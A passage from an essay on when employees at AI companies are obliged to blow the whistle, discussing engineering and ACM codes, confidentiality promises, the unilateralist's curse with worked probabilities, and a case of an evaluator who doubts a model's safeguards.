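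Murphy's view is fairer to the engineer, but it doesn't help the people in danger. It is also implausible when helping is easy. If two strangers pass a pond where two children are drowning, each should pull one out. If one stranger walks away, almost nobody thinks the other may leave the second child to drown because she has done her share. Murphy's limit is easier to accept if the second rescue would probably ruin her.

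An employee may have a duty to organise even if she has no duty to speak alone. Virginia Held argued in 1970 that we can sometimes blame an unorganised collection of people for failing to organise itself. Suppose three employees want to stop a release, and a warning from any one of them would fail. Each can still ask whether the other two will join her, which is usually much less risky than a public warning.

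Institutions could make it easier for employees to dissent together. Hersh (2022), in *Whistleblowers Heroes or Traitors*, describes De Maria's 1992 proposal that governments encourage collective dissent at work, or whistleblowing as a kind of class action. Hersh doubts that governments or organisations will adopt it if they want to limit whistleblowers to correcting specific abuses.

### What professional codes require

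The code of the US National Society of Professional Engineers requires members to put the public's health, safety and welfare first and to serve their employer faithfully. Writers on engineering ethics usually hold that the duty to the public comes first when the two conflict, according to *Whistle-blowing and morality*. *Responsibility and Creativity in Engineering* likewise describes rules that give public safety priority over a client's confidentiality. If managers overrule an engineer in a way that endangers life or property, she must notify the employer and any other appropriate authority.

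The code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society for computing, is closer to AI work. It obliges members to report signs of risks that might result in harm. The 2018 version says only that "it may be necessary" to blow the whistle if leaders don't act. It also warns that careless reports can do harm, and says members with confidential evidence of a violation should disclose it only to appropriate authorities.

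An overruled engineer therefore has a fairly definite duty to tell someone beyond her managers, while a computing professional must decide for herself whether to do so. Neither code excuses a member from reporting a danger just because colleagues have also seen it.

Both codes have little force at frontier AI companies, because most AI researchers are not licensed engineers and none has to join the ACM. But *Ethics and the organizational person* (1991) argues that engineers have the same responsibilities as any other employee in a similar position. If that is right, a researcher has the duty even without joining a professional body.

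### Loyalty, promises and false alarms

According to Oxford University Press, some scholars consider whistleblowing disloyal by definition, though others dispute this. An employee owes something to the teammates who trusted her, which is a good reason to tell the colleague who ran a faulty test before telling the board, so that he can correct it. If he refuses, her duty to her teammates is a poor reason to stay silent and let strangers face the danger.

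A promise of confidentiality is a more serious obstacle. Jeffrey Wigand, a former researcher at the tobacco company Brown & Williamson, exposed the industry's cover-up of research on the harm of smoking in 1993. CFA Institute's *The Responsibility to Lie and the Obligation to Report* (2013) describes such a person as having two binding ethical obligations and being forced to break one. One defence of Wigand is that nobody has to keep a promise that harms others. But he could point to research on a product that was already killing people, while an AI employee may only be able to predict harm. If she could break her promise whenever she predicted harm, it would mean very little. Some of the secrets it covers, such as ways round a model's safeguards, also protect the public as well as the company.

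The employee could also be mistaken. Unjustified whistleblowing can harm an organisation, as TU Delft's *When is whistle blowing morally required?* points out. A false alarm about a model could delay a useful product, damage the reputations of careful colleagues and make the next warning easier to ignore.

### The unilateralist's curse

Mistakes become more likely when many people could each act alone. *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) explains that the winner of an auction may have paid too much, because all the other bidders thought the item was worth less. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) applies the same reasoning to people who want only to do good.

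Suppose several employees have seen confidential test results that would help attackers more than regulators, so that publishing them would do more harm than good and has a true value of −1. Each employee estimates that value independently, with a random error that has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1, and publishes if her estimate is above zero. Each then has a 16% chance of publishing by mistake, and the chance that at least one of N employees does so is 1 − 0.84^N.

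| Employees who could publish | Chance that at least one does so by mistake |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16% |
| 2 | 29% |
| 4 | 50% |
| 10 | 82% |

The person with the most extreme estimate decides for everyone, which causes trouble even though nobody here is selfish and the estimates are right on average.

Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the physicist Joseph Rotblat, who realised in 1939 that uranium could make an extremely powerful bomb. He first vowed to tell no one, but when war broke out he feared a German bomb and told colleagues, which set off Britain's atomic bomb project. He later decided that he had overestimated the German threat, but by then he could not take the information back.

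One remedy for the curse is for each person to require a higher estimate before acting. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that if harmful and useful disclosures are equally likely beforehand, each of four people should act only on an estimate above 1. In the example, that threshold reduces the chance that somebody publishes the harmful results from 50% to 9%. If publishing had a true value of +1, the chance would fall only from almost 100% to 94%.

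But this assumes that everyone who favours publishing goes ahead, and an employee may keep quiet out of fear or because she is waiting for a colleague. If only one in five of those who favour publishing goes ahead, a group of four employees publishes the harmful results 12% of the time even without a higher bar, and the useful results only 52% of the time. At a company where people are that afraid, missed warnings are a bigger problem than false alarms, and asking staff to hold back further would cause more of them to be missed.

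Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States. Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that he would probably have kept them secret if he had imagined a vote among everyone cleared to read them. The reply *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* emphasises their concession that history may not favour conformity. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember the successes of lone dissenters better than the failures, and that an imagined vote could include outsiders. They also suggest that the curse may have done some good in the past by offsetting too much deference to authority.

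Companies face the unilateralist's curse too. If five companies could each release a dangerous model, the one that most underestimates the danger is the most likely to do so. A warning from its staff may correct that error.

Another remedy is to share evidence and reasoning before acting, or to hold a vote. This can be risky for an employee. If each colleague she consults has a 10% chance of telling her manager, consulting five gives her a 41% chance of exposure. Her company may also forbid her to show the results to another team, and Bostrom and colleagues recognise that sharing information is sometimes the act in dispute. She could try to guess how her colleagues would vote, but she will often guess wrong if they hide their worries.

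The danger of acting alone also depends on whether the action can be undone. A mistaken email to the board may waste an afternoon, but nobody can withdraw a method for bypassing a model's safeguards once it is published. The curse is therefore a strong argument against posting technical details online, but a very weak one against writing to the board.

### An evaluator with two colleagues who agree

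Suppose an evaluator thinks that the safeguards on a model due for release in three weeks are too weak. She has told her manager, who disagreed. Two colleagues have told her privately that they agree with her.

De George would not yet allow her to go public, because she hasn't tried the safety committee or the board. If the board next meets in a month, she can't try every channel in time, and his conditions make no exception for urgent cases. Ceva and Bocchiola's account supports her taking the concern further within the company as part of her job. On Davis's view, she may owe more if managers plan to cite her tests as proof of safety, and she should at least refuse to endorse that claim.

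She should also ask her two colleagues to sign with her. They already know what she thinks, so asking them is much safer than approaching someone new. If the three reached their views separately, their agreement is also a check on her judgement. With errors like those in the test results example, one person would misjudge whether to complain 16% of the time, but a majority of three would do so only 7% of the time. But she shouldn't insist that everybody agree, because all three would recognise a sound complaint only 60% of the time.

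These two may be the only colleagues who agree with her. If seven others have seen the same tests and think the safeguards are good enough, she needs to find out why before she treats the three of them as a majority.

If both colleagues refuse to sign, she should still write to the safety committee alone. Their refusal doesn't make the model any safer, and the company hired her to report this kind of problem. She can say that others share her view, but she shouldn't name them without permission.

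Suppose the committee and the board both reject her complaint. If all she has is a log she can't share and a forecast that competent experts dispute, we could admire her for resigning in public but hardly blame her for staying silent. If she has documents showing that the company lied about a test, thousands of lives are at risk, and a regulator has the power to stop the release, she ought to report the lie even if nobody joins her.
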